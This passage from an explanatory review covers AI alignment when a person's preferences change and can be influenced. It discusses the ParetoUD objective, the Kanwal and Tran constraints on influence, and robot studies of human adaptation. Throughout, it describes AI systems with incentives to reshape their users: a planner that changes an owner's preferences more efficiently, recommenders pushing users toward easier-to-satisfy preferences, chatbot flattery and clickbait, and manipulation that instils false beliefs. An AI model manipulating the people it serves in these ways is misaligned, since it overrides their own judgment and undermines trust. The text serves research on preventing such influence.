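ParetoUD, which stands for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is their own proposal. A policy π must first satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it couldn't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Inaction always passes the first test, but it can fail the second. Their example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which is better, but every version agrees that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

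In the laptop example, the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means having no robot, which scores 0, then a robot that always takes the wide route passes, and so does one that crosses the laptop on up to a third of its trips. If it means that the robot keeps taking the wide route, then a robot that ever crosses the laptop fails, because the original owner would be worse off. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. It's especially hard for a car in traffic, which affects other drivers even if it stops.

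By the assessment in "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions", only ParetoUD and the constrained real-time objective avoided clearly undesirable behaviour in all five of the paper's main worked examples. They did so mostly by doing nothing, which would make a robot safe in this sense but not useful.

### Why better planning doesn't settle it

An ordinary Markov decision process can represent changes in θ if θ is part of the state, and a single reward function can depend on it. But Carroll and colleagues argue that this formulation either chooses an objective implicitly or leaves the choice open. The obvious reward function scores each step by the θ the person has at that step, which is the real-time objective and has all its faults. An engineer who wants a different objective still has to specify which θ to use to score each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that once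 the engineer has chosen any of the eight objectives, the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process, if necessary by including the whole history in the state.

Joint estimation and control doesn't supply one either. It determines how a robot should act when it is unsure what the owner wants. In the laptop example, the robot could know both versions of the owner exactly, and that the change takes five trips, without knowing which version to serve. A joint planner with the real-time objective could even do more harm than a simpler one, because it would learn how quickly each owner gets used to things and use that to change them more efficiently. Assistance games avoid the problem by assuming that θ never changes.

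Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own analysis, which assumes the reward functions and their dynamics are known. In practice, a system would have to learn them, which adds to the difficulty.

### Acceptable influence

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People often help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. Societies also make collective decisions despite proofs that no method of combining people's preferences is perfect. An assistant might therefore make acceptable trade-offs even if no objective is right in every case. Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people express preferences about how their own preferences change, so the owner of the home robot could say, "Don't try to get me used to it." Their model can't represent such preferences directly.

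Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this suggestion. They argue that influence is unavoidable and often good, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it, and they consider ParetoUD too conservative. (They say that inaction always satisfies it, which overlooks cases like Taylor's.) In their proposal, a system improves its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change that person. One limit concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values:

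Σ γᵗ · D(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε

D measures how strongly these layers conflict over what to do, γ discounts later conflict, and ε is the most conflict the system may cause. Another limit requires that the person, looking back with their final preferences, would not have wanted a readily available alternative. Further limits are meant to protect people's beliefs and prevent manipulation.

The limit based on looking back wouldn't protect Bob, because once he is a believer, he fully endorses what happened to him. He would need the limits on manipulation and false beliefs, and designers would have to decide how much influence those limits allow. Kanwal and Tran describe their mathematics as a starting point and report no experiment. Their proposal does make it easier for designers and users to debate specific choices, such as how far a robot may shift someone's preferences in a year.

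### What studies of robots have found

Researchers have good evidence that people change how they act around a robot over repeated encounters. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* tested a robot car that used a fixed model of the human driver and earned reward for slowing that driver down. Forty-five people online and ten in a driving simulator each met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. By the end, the online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often than at the start, and the simulator drivers got significantly further along the road (both p < .001). The simulator drivers had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so they probably weren't just getting better at driving.

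This adaptation isn't evidence that θ changed. Participants earned points for making progress and avoiding collisions, and the scoring stayed the same throughout. The simplest explanation is that they learned what the car would do and found better ways to earn points.

The researchers then built a planner that predicts how people will adapt, and tested versions of it on 11 people with a drone and 20 people in a driving simulator. Over more than 25 encounters, it maintained its influence better than earlier methods. They count a robot as influential only if it changes the person's behaviour and earns more reward by doing so, which excludes the accidental changes that Carroll and colleagues include. They also criticise DR-MDPs for assuming that the rule for how people change is fixed, when it may shift as someone gets to know the robot.

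Robots can also change people's trust. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) compared three ways of controlling a car that repeatedly met the same human drivers. Drivers gave the highest trust ratings (median 5) to a car that yielded openly, but they took increasing advantage of it. They gave the lowest ratings (median 2) to a car that always exerted its influence. A third car, which adapted its behaviour, held drivers back about as much as the second but got a significantly higher median rating of 3 (p = .0128). In a DR-MDP, trust could count as part of θ, because θ includes beliefs that affect a person's judgements. But lower trust in one car doesn't show that a driver has come to value speed or safety differently.

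*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) provides the closest evidence to a change in what people want. In the study, blind people used a navigation robot in repeated sessions over several weeks. Participants often revised their first opinions, and what they did early on didn't always match what they later preferred. Some became more confident with the robot, while others stayed the same or lost confidence in the third week. They also learned to read its movements, such as backing up and pivoting when it was searching for a path. Their preferences may have changed because they understood the robot better, or because they were still finding out what they liked. Either would be a problem for a robot with a fixed θ̂, but neither would mean that the robot's choices had moved their preferences in a particular direction.

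The evidence from deployed systems is mostly about recommenders and chatbots. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the DR-MDP extends earlier work on recommenders, which can gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait and flattery by chatbots as behaviour their analysis would predict. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw altered the emotions they expressed, and another in which people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarised. These experiments show that a system can affect people on a large scale, but they measured expressed emotion and polarisation, not reward parameters.

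There is reason to expect that robots could do the same. Kanwal and Tran review psychological research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A robot that makes one choice easier every day could have a similar effect, as the kitchen robot does in the model. To test this, researchers could measure people's preferences, randomly assign them to live with robots that behave differently, and measure their preferences again when the robot is absent. None of these robot studies did that. For now, the claim that a robot can change its user's reward parameters rests on constructed examples, evidence from other technologies, and robot studies that measured behaviour, trust or opinions.
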